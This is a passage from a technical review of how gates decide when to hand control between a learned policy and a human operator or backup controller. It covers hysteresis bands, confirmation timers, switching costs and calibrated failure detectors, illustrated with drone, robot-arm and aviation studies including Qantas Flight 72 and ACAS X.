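The untrusted controller regains control only when the drone is in a "safer" set of states, from which no sequence of commands could lead to a collision within 2Δ. Desai and colleagues prove that it will then keep control for at least Δ. This guarantee does little to prevent chatter, because the gate decides only once every Δ anyway. To get longer turns, the designer must make the safer set smaller than the proof requires. Desai and colleagues leave this choice to the programmer and warn that too small a gap between the two boundaries can increase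 switching.

Their own drone had one module with a wide gap between its takeover and return boundaries and one with no gap. The battery module landed the drone when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and allowed normal flight again only above 85%. The obstacle-avoidance module used the 2Δ limit as both boundaries. With this module, the drone took 14 seconds on average to fly a short course, compared with 10 for the untrusted controller alone, which sometimes crashed, and 24 for the backup alone.

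In 104 hours of simulated flight, the backup took control 109 times to prevent a likely failure, and the untrusted controllers still had control more than 96% of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times, each time because the computer didn't run the backup's program soon enough after the gate had chosen the backup. Confirmation counts and cooldowns add this kind of delay on purpose.

### Minimum turns for human supervisors

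Most robot fleets have fewer supervisors than robots, so a long turn with one robot leaves others waiting. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces an allocation system that ranks robots by how much they need help. A supervisor who takes over a robot must stay with it for a minimum number of steps, and then moves to another unless the first is still a high priority.

Hoque and colleagues tested minimum supervisor turns of 1, 5, 20, 50, 100 and 500 steps with 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors. The fleet achieved the most per unit of supervisor time with a minimum of five steps. Supervisors left too early when the minimum was one step, and stayed longer than the robot needed them when it was 20 or more. Very long turns also reduced the number of tasks the fleet completed, because robots that had fallen over or dropped an object had to wait longer for a reset.

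The supervisors in these tests were programs that had perfect information about each robot's situation and could switch between robots instantly. Five steps is therefore no guide to how long a person's turn should be. A person would need extra time at the start of each turn, which would make very short turns less useful and probably raise the best minimum. The experiment does show that the minimum can be too long as well as too short, even when switching takes no time.

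### Deadbands and delay timers

Plant engineers can choose between the same two remedies for chattering alarms. A deadband is a hysteresis band for an alarm, and a delay timer is a confirmation count in which the measurement must stay beyond the trip point for a set time. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide to alarm systems, suggests starting with a deadband of 5% of the measuring range for flows and levels, 2% for pressures and 1% for temperatures. Its suggested delays of 15 seconds for flows and pressures and 60 seconds for levels and temperatures would be far too long for an aircraft on approach.

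Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011), in *On expected detection delays for alarm systems with deadbands and delay-timers*, calculate how much later each remedy makes an alarm sound. A simpler calculation illustrates the trade-off for a gate. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 1, its normal average is 0, and each reading is independent of the last. If each reading has a probability p of exceeding the threshold, the average number of readings until n in a row exceed it is

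(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)·pⁿ)

With a threshold of 2, p is 0.023 in normal conditions. At 20 readings a second, a gate that acts on any single high reading makes a false request about every 2.2 seconds, while a gate that waits for three in a row does so about every 72 minutes. The single-reading gate would need a threshold of 4.23 to match that rate. The table compares how long these two gates take, on average, to request help after a problem suddenly raises the score's average.

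| New average score | Three readings above 2 | One reading above 4.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 s | 3.9 s |
| 3 | 0.21 s | 0.46 s |
| 6 | 0.15 s | 0.05 s |

The confirmation count is better at detecting a persistent, moderate problem, because the score soon produces three fairly high readings in a row but rarely a very high one. The higher threshold responds faster in a sudden emergency. A gate can combine them by requesting help after three readings above 2 or one reading above a much higher threshold.

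### Why correlated readings weaken a count

The confirmation count did so well in this comparison because we assumed independent readings, which makes three high readings in a row very unlikely without a real problem. But a high score is usually still high a twentieth of a second later, whether the cause is a real problem or glare on the camera.

Suppose successive readings have a correlation of 0.9. Each reading still has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2 in normal conditions, but after one reading exceeds 2, the next has a 59% chance of exceeding it too. Three high readings in a row are therefore more than 600 times as likely as with independent readings. The gate with the higher threshold doesn't have this problem, since correlation doesn't change the chance that any one reading exceeds 4.23.

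The gate has to space out its readings to get nearly independent evidence. The score in the earlier examples, sampled ten times a second, has a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive readings, and this falls to 0.1 only when readings are about 2.2 seconds apart. Three readings with that spacing take about 4.4 seconds, which may be too long to wait for help.

Designers should specify a confirmation rule in seconds rather than in readings. If they speed up a gate from 10 to 50 readings a second and leave the count at three, the three readings cover a fifth of the time and are more alike, so the rule filters out much less noise.

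### Choosing the window

Another drawback of requiring consecutive readings is that one low reading during a real problem restarts the count. Some systems instead require a certain number of high readings within a window. *SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) does this for a laboratory robot that lifts vials, moves them and inserts them into a rack. Its score, like ThriftyDAgger's novelty score, measures how much several versions of the policy disagree about the next movement. If disagreement is high often enough in more than two of the seven components of the movement, a slower, rule-based program takes over.

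Jones and colleagues tried counts of 1 to 10 high readings in windows of 8 to 10. They compared the rules by F1 score, which is high only if a rule flags most of the failures and raises few false alarms. Eight high readings worked best for all three tasks, with scores of 0.87 to 0.91. A count of one scored 0.67. If half the runs failed, a rule that flagged every run would get the same score, so a single high reading may have carried no useful information. With ten high readings, the scores fell slightly, to between 0.84 and 0.89.

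Longer windows detected problems later and raised more false alarms, since high readings had more chances to add up. Shorter windows were more likely to miss brief but critical peaks. The policy output a movement 50 times a second, so if the gate took a reading for each one, eight readings would take only 0.16 seconds.

With five versions of the policy, the backup raised the success rate for moving vials from 64% to 98%. But it sometimes took over at a bad moment and tipped the object, because the counting rule checks only whether the policy is uncertain, not whether the robot is halfway through a grasp. The rule also missed some failures, since the policy could leave a vial badly seated in the rack without its disagreement ever exceeding the threshold.

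### All three rules in one system

*Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (Sun, Li and Tian, October 2026) describes a system that combines a windowed count, a cooldown and an emergency threshold. A learned policy, π0.5, normally controls the robot arm, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can take over when π0.5 needs help.

The system calculates a help score after every five actions. It calls Astra if at least four of the last five scores exceed a threshold. After a call, it waits for six more scores before this rule can trigger another. If a score exceeds a second, higher threshold, the system calls Astra immediately, even during this cooldown.

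At π0.5's normal speed of about eight actions a second, a new problem takes nearly two seconds to produce four high scores. The cooldown lasts about 3.6 seconds. In the simulated tasks, the robot could safely wait for Astra, so the experiment doesn't show what problems these delays would cause in a moving vehicle.

Sun and colleagues ran 200 episodes. The system consulted Astra in 61, and in 48 of those Astra returned control at once without moving the robot. All 48 episodes succeeded, so returning control was evidently the right decision. Overall, the robot succeeded in 195 episodes, compared with 191 for π0.5 alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

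Sun and colleagues checked whether the first requests had been necessary by returning to the states where they occurred and letting π0.5 continue alone. It succeeded in 78% of these trials, and in 96% of those from a group of simple object-handling tasks. They suggest that the help score had been trained on too many examples of failure in those tasks. A confirmation count can't correct this kind of error, because a score that is always too high easily passes a test of four readings out of five.

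An unnecessary call to a language model takes some time and computing. A human operator in its place would have received control in 61 episodes and found nothing to do in 48 of them. Operators who repeatedly find nothing to do may start to treat requests as false alarms.

### When the timer holds the wrong controller in place

The main objection to timers is that they may keep the wrong side in control just when a handover is most urgent. Giving a dwell time only to the more trusted side, as Jäger and colleagues did in 2025, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the trusted side can also fail.

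Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a case from May 2016 in which a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision protection then took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

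The aircraft lost more than 900 feet a second on average, so if a timer had blocked the machine for about three more seconds, the aircraft could have lost all its remaining height. If the student had just taken over from an autopilot, even a short dwell time for the pilot could have been fatal.

Sun and colleagues' higher threshold is one answer to this objection. The gate applies its timers to ordinary scores but bypasses them in an emergency. If the emergency threshold is several standard deviations above the average score, noise rarely pushes the score that high, so the bypass brings back very little chatter.

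The bypass must work in both directions. In a system that mostly defers to a pilot, an emergency usually calls for the pilot's help quickly, but if the pilot is unconscious, the machine needs to help. The bypass also works only if the score reflects the emergency. It would not have helped with SAFE-CHEM's badly seated vials, and a faulty score could trigger it when there is no emergency.

### Qantas Flight 72

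On 7 October 2008, false readings on an Airbus A330 airliner got past timers designed to filter them out. *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) describes the accident. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send brief false spikes. The autopilot disconnected, and about two minutes later, while the captain was flying by hand, the flight control computers suddenly pitched the nose down. They did it again less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

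The computers were using the spikes to estimate the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down to protect the aircraft. They normally used the average of two sensors, and compared each of these with the median of all three. Two timing rules dealt with disagreements:

- If a sensor strayed too far from the median, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
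- If it stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected that unit's data for the rest of the flight.

The rejection rule works like a confirmation count that ends in a latch. Each spike was too short to trigger the latch. The 1.2-second hold removed single spikes, but when it ended, the computers accepted the next value they received. If a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first, they treated it as real. The false angle was over 50 degrees, compared with about 2 degrees in normal cruise, so the average of the two sensors would have been about 26 degrees. The computers responded with a strong nose-down command.

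A hold of a different length would only have changed the spacing at which spikes could get through. An emergency bypass based on the same average would have been worse. The false readings looked more dangerous than almost anything the aircraft would really encounter, so the bypass would have let the first spike through without waiting for a second.

A gate that uses timers can have the same weakness. If it ignores the score during a cooldown and acts on the first reading afterwards, a fault that repeats at the right interval can trigger a handover after every cooldown. The gate should instead require a fresh series of readings after the timer expires. It should also log rejected spikes, since many short faults in a minute are good evidence of a broken sensor.

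For the emergency bypass, the gate needs evidence from a source that is unlikely to fail in the same way. On Flight 72, the other two angle-of-attack sensors were working, so the median of all three would have stayed near 2 degrees no matter how many spikes the faulty unit produced or how far apart they were.

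## Switching costs and the optimal handover rule

Designers usually set bands and timers by trial and error. They can instead assign a cost to each handover and calculate which rule has the lowest total cost. The resulting rule is a hysteresis band whose width depends on that handover cost and on how long conditions usually last.

### Three kinds of cost

Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team via 2-Layer Markov Decision Processes*, give the published version of the model that Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues introduced in 2020. The total cost of an episode is the sum, over all steps, of

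E(sₜ, aₜ) + C(dₜ) + X(dₜ, dₜ₋₁)

E is the environment cost, such as the cost of hitting something or straying from the approach path. C is the cost of having a particular party in control, which is usually higher for a person than for a machine. X is the switching cost, which is zero if the same party stays in control.

In one of the group's driving simulations, the penalty was 10 for hitting a car, 0.2 for each step of human driving and 0.1 for each handover. Bringing in the driver for one step and then returning control therefore added a penalty of 0.4. If it affected no other penalties, this was worthwhile when it lowered the chance of hitting a car by more than 4 percentage points.

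### Why the best rule has a band

Dynamic programming finds the cheapest rule by working backwards from the end of the episode. Let V(s, d) be the lowest expected cost from state s onwards if d had control at the previous step. Then

V(s, d) = the minimum over d′ of [ X(d′, d) + Q(s, d′) ]

Q(s, d′) = C(d′) + the expected value of [ E(s, a) + V(s′, d′) ]

Here d′ is the party that gets control now, a is the action it takes and s′ is the state that follows. V is zero after the last step, so we can calculate it backward from the last step.

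Q leaves out the cost of any handover at the present step. The operator's advantage in state s is therefore

D(s) = Q(s, policy) − Q(s, operator)

If a handover to the operator costs k₁ and one back to the policy costs k₂, the cheapest rule gives control to

- the operator, if D(s) is above k₁
- the policy, if D(s) is below −k₂
- whoever had it at the previous step, if D(s) lies in between.

This is the two-threshold rule, with D as the score. The width of the band, k₁ + k₂, is the cost of handing control over and back again. For example, if k₁ is 3 and k₂ is 1, an operator's advantage of 2 is too small to justify interrupting the operator, but an operator who is already flying should keep control. If both switching costs are zero, the band shrinks to a single threshold at zero.

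Most gates use a simpler signal than D, such as the policy's uncertainty. A hysteresis band on uncertainty approximates the optimal rule only if uncertainty rises and falls with the operator's advantage.

### Easy and hard conditions

Suppose a flight alternates between easy conditions, which suit the policy, and hard ones, which suit the pilot. Each step lasts one second, and conditions stay the same from one step to the next with probability q. Having the better-suited side in control lowers the cost by δ per step, and each handover, in either direction, adds k.

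A gate that follows the conditions makes a handover whenever they change, which costs (1 − q)k per step on average. A gate that never switches has the wrong side in control half the time and loses δ/2 per step. Following the conditions is therefore cheaper if

k < δ / (2(1 − q))

The 2 accounts for the two handovers in each spell of hard conditions, one to the pilot and one back. The backward calculation gives the same limit, so no other rule has a lower long-run cost than the better of these two. The last column of the table assumes a cost of 3δ per handover. The cost of never switching is 0.5δ per step in every row.

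| q | Average length of a spell | Highest handover cost worth paying | Cost per step of following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 s | δ | 1.5δ |
| 0.8 | 5 s | 2.5δ | 0.6δ |
| 0.9 | 10 s | 5δ | 0.3δ |
| 0.99 | 100 s | 50δ | 0.03δ |

With the same handover cost, a gate should therefore ignore conditions that change every two seconds and follow those that last ten.

Running this gate faster doesn't make it chatter more. Doubling the number of steps per second halves both the saving per step and the chance that conditions change in one step, so the limit on k stays about the same.

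### Conditions in between

Real conditions vary by degrees. Suppose the pilot's advantage is r per second, which is negative when the policy is better. Suppose also that conditions last T seconds on average and then change at random, with no tendency to favour either side. The backward calculation then gives the rule of handing over only if the other side's advantage multiplied by T is more than k.

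For example, if k is 5 and T is 10 seconds, the pilot gets control when r rises above 0.5 and keeps it until r falls below −0.5.

If the policy is usually better than the pilot, both thresholds move up by the same amount, so the pilot gets control less readily and gives it up sooner. The gap between the thresholds remains (k₁ + k₂)/T. A designer can therefore estimate the width of the band from handover costs and the length of a typical spell, and its position from how often each side is better.

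### A policy with a lasting fault

In these examples, the conditions changed no matter who had control. The sinking aircraft is different because the policy causes the problem and the pilot corrects it. Relative to the approach path, the aircraft loses 0.4 metres of height a second under the policy and regains 0.6 under the pilot.

Suppose the band is W metres wide and centred on the path, and ignore the pilot's reaction time. The policy takes W/0.4 seconds to cross the band and the pilot takes W/0.6 seconds to cross back, so there are two handovers every 4.17W seconds. The aircraft is W/4 metres from the path on average. If each metre costs 1 per second and each handover costs k, the total cost per second is

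0.48k/W + W/4

This is lowest when W = √(1.92k). If a handover is as bad as being one metre off the path for 30 seconds, k is 30 and the best band is 7.6 metres wide. The pilot then flies for about 13 seconds at a time and the policy for about 19. If a handover were four times as bad, the best band would be twice as wide and each turn twice as long. Leaving the harm of handovers out of the calculation sets k to zero. The best width is then zero, and the rule produces chatter, with control switching as often as the gate allows.

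Sharing control may still be worse than leaving it with the pilot, who could fly the whole approach on the path without any handovers. With k at 30, sharing has a cost of about 3.8 per second from handovers and distance from the path, and it frees the pilot for 60% of the time. It is worthwhile only if the cost assigned to each second of the pilot's time is more than about 6.3, which is higher than the cost of a second spent six metres off the path. Otherwise, the lowest-cost rule leaves the pilot in control until the fault is gone.

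### Learning the rule from experience

Calculating D requires a model of how the policy and the operator act, and a model of how the aircraft or car responds. Balazadeh and colleagues give an algorithm that learns both while choosing who has control. It divides each step into two layers. In the first, the gate selects the policy or the operator, which then chooses an action. In the second, the environment responds to that action in the same way regardless of who chose it.

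A standard learning algorithm treats the whole step as one event, such as "the driver had control and the car ended up in the left lane", so it has to start again if a different driver gets in. An algorithm that models the driver and the road in separate layers only has to relearn how the driver steers, because the road responds to a left turn in the same way whoever is driving. The two-layer algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each unknown probability and plans as if the most favourable ones were true, which leads it to try options it has little data on.

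Balazadeh and colleagues tested this on a simulated three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars. They had trained the machine driver on a road without traffic. The simulated human estimated the cost of each cell ahead, with some random error, and chose the cell with the lowest estimate. With one driver, the new algorithm did about as well as a standard one. With ten drivers of different skill, it shared what it had learned about the road across drivers and accumulated much less unnecessary cost than the standard algorithm.

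The algorithm learned to rely on the machine in light traffic and switch to the human in heavy traffic. When the researchers removed the costs of switching and of human control, the algorithm brought in the human more often in heavy traffic. Because they removed both costs together, we can't tell how much of the change came from the switching cost.

### Deferring now or at the next step

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) applies similar backward reasoning to treatment decisions. At each step, its method, Sequential Learning-to-Defer, compares having the clinician choose the treatment now with having the machine's policy choose now and allowing the system to defer at the next step. Both options include later deferrals under the same rule.

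The system defers if the probability that the first future is better by more than a penalty c exceeds a set threshold. It estimates this probability by comparing the two futures in many models of how patients respond, all consistent with the recorded data.

Sequential Learning-to-Defer takes later rewards into account, so it can defer before anything has gone wrong. In an artificial task with eight states, state 6 gave a reward of −5 and every other state gave +1. The policy tended to choose poor actions in states 2, 3 and 4, which made it more likely to reach state 6 later. Sequential Learning-to-Defer deferred in those earlier states, while a version that considered only immediate rewards did not defer until state 6.

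The table compares average rewards, leaving out the deferral fee. In the diabetes test, a program played the clinician.

| Test | Policy alone | Expert alone | With deferral | Steps deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

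The combination can beat the expert because neither side is better in every state. In the first HIV case, though, the difference between the combination and the expert is within the margin of error.

This method looks ahead, but it has no hysteresis. Joshi and colleagues apply the penalty to every step the clinician handles, so it corresponds to C in the switching model, not X. The gate's choice doesn't depend on who acted at the previous step. The penalty moves the single threshold from zero to c but doesn't add a second one. The lack of hysteresis matters little when decisions are 15 minutes apart, as in the diabetes simulator, or several months apart, as in the HIV data. At twenty decisions a second, the same rule could chatter whenever the advantage hovered around c.

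### Flip-Team

A person may also try to take control and fail, for instance because the interface responds too slowly. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) includes this possibility in a model of switching between a human and a machine. It treats the two as players in a game with a shared goal, and adds a version in which their goals differ somewhat. Banik and Hovakimyan developed the shared-goal version further in 2026 as Flip-Team.

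In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) assign a cost *h* to the human acting to transfer control and a cost *a* to the machine doing so. When the machine has control, the human can try to override it alone, which costs *h* and succeeds with probability *p*. If both agree to the transfer, it always succeeds but costs *h* + *a*. Returning control to the machine also requires both to agree.

Let D again be the human's advantage in future cost. An override attempt gains pD on average, so it is worth making when D is at least h/p. A joint handover has an additional cost a but removes the 1 − p chance of failure, so it is better when D is above a/(1 − p). The human keeps control until the machine's advantage reaches h + a.

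With h = 0.3, a = 0.2 and p = 0.7, the human should try to override when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and the human and the machine should hand over jointly when D is above 0.67. Control returns to the machine when D falls to −0.5, so the hysteresis band runs from −0.5 to 0.43. A less reliable override raises the band's upper threshold, because the gain from success must be larger to justify an attempt that may fail.

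If p is below h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here, overriding alone is never the best choice. In that case the published rule hands over too late, because it leaves the machine in control until D reaches h/p, although a joint handover is worthwhile once D exceeds h + a. With p = 0.3, h/p is 1 and h + a is 0.5, so at D = 0.8 the rule leaves the machine in control even though a joint handover would cost 0.5 and save 0.8. The proof compares a joint handover with an override but not with leaving the machine in control.

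Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) change the meaning of p in the second paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*. They describe it as the human's tendency to intervene and propose estimating it from how often the person does so. But the formula includes the cost h whether or not the attempt works, which makes sense only for someone who has tried. An inattentive operator who never reaches for the controls doesn't incur that cost, so estimating p from the number of interventions could give the wrong thresholds.

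The second paper tests Flip-Team on a simulated four-rotor drone that has to descend to a set height. The "human" is a program that corrects errors quickly but at a high cost, and the autonomous controller corrects them more slowly at a lower cost. A threshold rule gives the human control when the combined error in height and speed is above 1, and returns control to the autonomous controller when the error is below 1. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs.

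| Method | Total cost | Handovers | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human only | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Autonomous only | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Single threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the human's and 11% lower than the autonomous controller's, but the paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%.

The single threshold did worst. It made about half as many handovers as Flip-Team, so chatter was not the cause, and it probably chose the wrong moments or the wrong side. In a lane-keeping simulation in the first paper, Flip-Team's worst-case cost was 19% lower than the autonomous controller's but only about 1% lower than with a human in control throughout.

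The quadrotor runs also show how much the result depends on the assumed costs. Each run lasted three seconds, and the human had control for about 1.7 seconds in total. A real person might need most of that time to notice the change. The cost of a handover was also proportional to the square of the drone's combined error in height and speed, so handovers close to the target had a cost near zero. This keeps the mathematics simple, but taking over still requires effort from a pilot when the aircraft is on its path.

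### Penalties for changing advice to pilots

ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend, uses a related method. The pilot keeps control throughout, so a change in advice isn't a handover. But a pilot who hears "climb" and then "descend" has to abandon one manoeuvre and start another, so frequent changes would be hard to follow, much like frequent handovers.

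*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the designers assigned a high cost to a near collision, a low cost to an alert, and further costs to reversing the advice or asking for a faster climb or descent. A computer then takes about ten minutes to work backwards from the moment of a possible collision and store the results in a table. In flight, the system consults the table once a second.

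These costs can produce a delay without a timer. If two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it may be best to wait and see which ends up higher before telling the pilot to climb or descend. Waiting avoids some unnecessary alerts and advice that the system would soon have to reverse. The older TCAS rules don't include such a delay.

Discouraging a change is safer than forbidding it. In 2002, two airliners with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. One crew followed TCAS's instruction to descend, while the other obeyed an air traffic controller and also descended, although TCAS had told them to climb. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, telling the first crew to climb instead would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS rules at the time didn't allow that reversal.

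A switching cost, unlike a ban on reversals, lets the system reverse its advice whenever doing so lowers the risk enough. If a collision counts as 1,000 times as bad as a reversal, the system reverses when that lowers the chance of a collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, report that allowing the first instruction to change significantly reduces the risk of collision, because nobody can know exactly where the aircraft will go. A switching cost has the same advantage over a fixed dwell time, since a large enough danger can always outweigh the cost.

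In simulated encounters, ACAS X cut collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. It gave more alerts than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, a situation its model didn't represent explicitly. These results reflect the whole method, so they don't show how much the penalties for changing advice contributed.

### If the costs are wrong

Nobody has measured the burden on a pilot of reversing a climb in units that compare directly with a collision. The ACAS X designers adjusted the switching costs until the system behaved acceptably. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that they first optimised it for safety and fewer alerts, then tuned it to suit pilots and normal operations. Federal Aviation Administration slides list the costs of reversing and strengthening advice among the settings. An automated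 search tries different values, and analysts interrupt it from time to time to add their preferences.

Adjusting the costs is still trial and error, but it has an advantage over adjusting thresholds directly. When the analysts change one cost, the computer recalculates the best advice for every situation, including those they didn't think of.

The cost estimates may not need to be exact either. For the sinking aircraft, overestimating k by a factor of two makes the band about 40% too wide but raises the combined cost of handovers and distance from the path by only 6%. A fourfold error raises it by 25%. In the example with easy and hard conditions, an error in k does no harm unless it puts k on the wrong side of the limit. If the limit is 5δ and the true k is 7δ, assuming 3δ results in a cost of 0.7δ per step instead of 0.5δ.

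The studies of drivers and pilots described earlier can therefore be useful even though they measure time and workload rather than switching cost. They may be precise enough for a designer to judge whether a handover does as much harm as two seconds of poor control or as much as twenty.

### Putting everything on one scale

It is harder to justify adding together a pilot's workload, a few metres of height and the risk of a collision. A designer can avoid part of this problem by limiting the number of handovers and finding the lowest-cost rule within that limit. For the sinking aircraft, a limit of four handovers a minute gives a band 7.2 metres wide. The earlier formula gives the same band for a handover cost of 27, so choosing the limit also sets a cost. But an experienced pilot can probably judge a limit of four handovers a minute more easily than a cost of 27.

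Like LazyDAgger's burden formula, a sum of costs does not depend on how handovers are spaced. The designer could raise k for a short time after each handover, but the gate would then have to track the time since the last one. A simpler solution is to keep a short dwell time alongside the switching cost, with a bypass for emergencies.

If a collision has a finite cost, avoiding enough handovers can outweigh a small increase in collision risk. A designer who finds that unacceptable can cap the risk first and use switching costs only to choose among the rules that stay under the cap.

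### Operators who change

The backward calculation also assumes that we can predict how the operator will act after a handover. Balazadeh and colleagues show that their method still works if the operator acts differently just after taking over, as long as the model has separate probabilities for the operator's first step in control and for later steps.

At twenty steps a second, the first step after a handover lasts a twentieth of a second, but drivers in the Leeds simulator needed ten seconds before they really began to steer. Covering those ten seconds would take 200 versions of the operator's behaviour, one for each step. Keeping track of the time since the last handover would increase the driving simulation's states from about 1,900 to about 375,000, and the algorithm would need much more experience to learn them all.

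A delay also reduces the benefit of each handover. In the example with easy and hard conditions, suppose the pilot does no better than the policy for the first few seconds. Some spells of hard conditions will then end before the pilot can help. If spells last ten seconds on average, the highest handover cost at which handing over is still worthwhile falls from 5δ to about 4δ for a two-second delay, 3.3δ for four seconds and 1.7δ for ten. A gate designed as if the pilot were effective immediately will therefore hand over too often, even if its value for k is correct.

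Pilots also vary in whether and when they respond. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that collision-avoidance advice can become less safe if the calculation wrongly assumes that pilots always respond in the same way. They extend the method to pilots whose responses vary. The version of ACAS X that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe also allows for a wide range of response delays.

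A gate could use a similar range for the time a pilot needs to take over. But collision warnings have been in use for decades, and the designers had radar recordings of more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS gave an alert. A designer of a learned gate has no comparable record of how pilots behave when a machine repeatedly gives them control and takes it back.

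## Handover decisions for a phase or a whole episode

Most of the gates described so far can re-evaluate who has control many times a second. A gate can instead decide once for a phase of a task, or once for a whole episode such as a landing. This prevents chatter between decisions, but it also means the gate can't correct a mistake until the next decision.

### Levels of decision and the latch

The table shows how many handovers each kind of gate could make in a three-minute landing at 20 steps a second.

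| Level | When the gate decides | Most handovers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 20 times a second | 3,600 |
| Block of ten actions | Twice a second | 360 |
| Phase | At the start of each of three phases | 3 |
| Episode | Once, before the approach begins | 1 |

Many robot policies plan several actions at once and carry out a block of them before looking at the scene again. The two policies tested in *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) plan 10 or 50 actions at a time and carry out the first five. A gate that checks only when the policy makes a new plan decides once per block, but it can still chatter if the blocks are short.

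A latch is a handover that nobody can undo until the episode or manoeuvre ends. In the traditional Simplex design, for example, the backup keeps control permanently. A latch limits reversals but not how often the gate checks the score, so a gate can check at every step and still hand over only once.

### How false triggers add up

Suppose a gate calls the operator by mistake at 1% of the steps at which the policy is doing well. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a 300-step episode is

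1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

To bring this down to 5%, the designer would need an error rate of about 0.017% per step, or one step in 5,800.

With a latch, the first mistaken handover lasts for the rest of the episode. Without one, the gate would make about three such mistakes per episode, and each could last a single step. The latch would leave the policy in control for only 94 of the 300 steps on average, and the operator would do the other 206 unnecessarily.

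In practice, successive scores are usually similar, so mistakes come in clusters and affect fewer episodes. The table gives approximate figures for a Gaussian score whose autocorrelation decays exponentially. In every row, 1% of readings exceed the threshold.

| Correlation between successive readings | Episodes with at least one false trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.9 | about 60% |
| 0.99 | about 15% |
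| 1 | 1% |

Mistakes can also depend on conditions that last for a whole run. If low sun causes false triggers at 20% of the steps in one landing out of twenty, and the other landings have none, the false-trigger rate still averages 1% per step, but only 5% of landings are affected.

A designer can therefore infer very little from a per-step rate about how many episodes will have a needless handover. Counting whole runs is better, as Tang and Zhi did when they reported how many undisturbed runs had a needless takeover.

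### Calibrating on the worst score in each run

A gate with a fixed threshold triggers during a run only if the highest score in that run exceeds the threshold. The designer can therefore record the highest score in each of several successful runs and set the threshold from those scores.

With 19 runs, for example, the designer could set the threshold at the highest recorded score. If the next successful run takes place in the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it ranks first and causes a false trigger is 1 in 20. This 5% limit per run holds however strongly the steps are correlated. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of past scores to limit future errors.

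Ten runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, and a limit of 1% needs at least 99 runs. The 5% limit for 19 runs is an average over all the sets the designer might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a threshold with a higher rate. *E-valuator* (2025) allows for this by choosing a threshold that keeps the rate below a limit α with probability at least 1 − δ. If α is 4% and δ is 1%, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

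### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. At each step, the model lists possible next actions and gives each a confidence. KnowNo discards actions below a threshold calibrated on whole runs, and asks a person for help unless exactly one action is left.

To set the threshold for tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues recorded the model's confidence in the correct action at each step and kept the lowest value from each task. If the user wants the robot to succeed in 75% of tasks, the threshold must be low enough that the correct action is on the list at every step in 75% of them.

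In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items in each of 50 trials. It succeeded in 74% of trials, very close to the target, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps but in 92% of trials. If each trial had three independent decisions, a 58% chance of asking at each would lead to at least one request in 93% of trials, close to the observed 92%.

KnowNo's guarantee limits how often the robot goes ahead with a wrong action, but not how often it interrupts someone. The guarantee also depends on the person always giving the right answer.

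### Failure detectors in 2025 and 2026

Many recent failure detectors limit the opposite error, an alarm in a run that would have succeeded. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector for robots that follow written instructions. An alarm at any time in a successful run counts as false. After an alarm, the robot stops or a person takes over, so the alarm works much like a latch. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the detector could still miss many failures.

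*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out that scores often drift during a run even when nothing is wrong. If the score normally rises from 0.1 to 0.4, a fixed threshold above 0.4 would miss an early problem that raises it to 0.35. SAFE instead sets the threshold at each moment to the average score of successful runs plus a margin. The margin is wide enough to keep a chosen share of those runs below the threshold from start to finish.

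A simpler method sets a separate threshold for each step using only the scores at that step, and provides no limit for the run as a whole. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compared all three methods on five robot tasks. The last column gives the average detection time as a share of the time limit.

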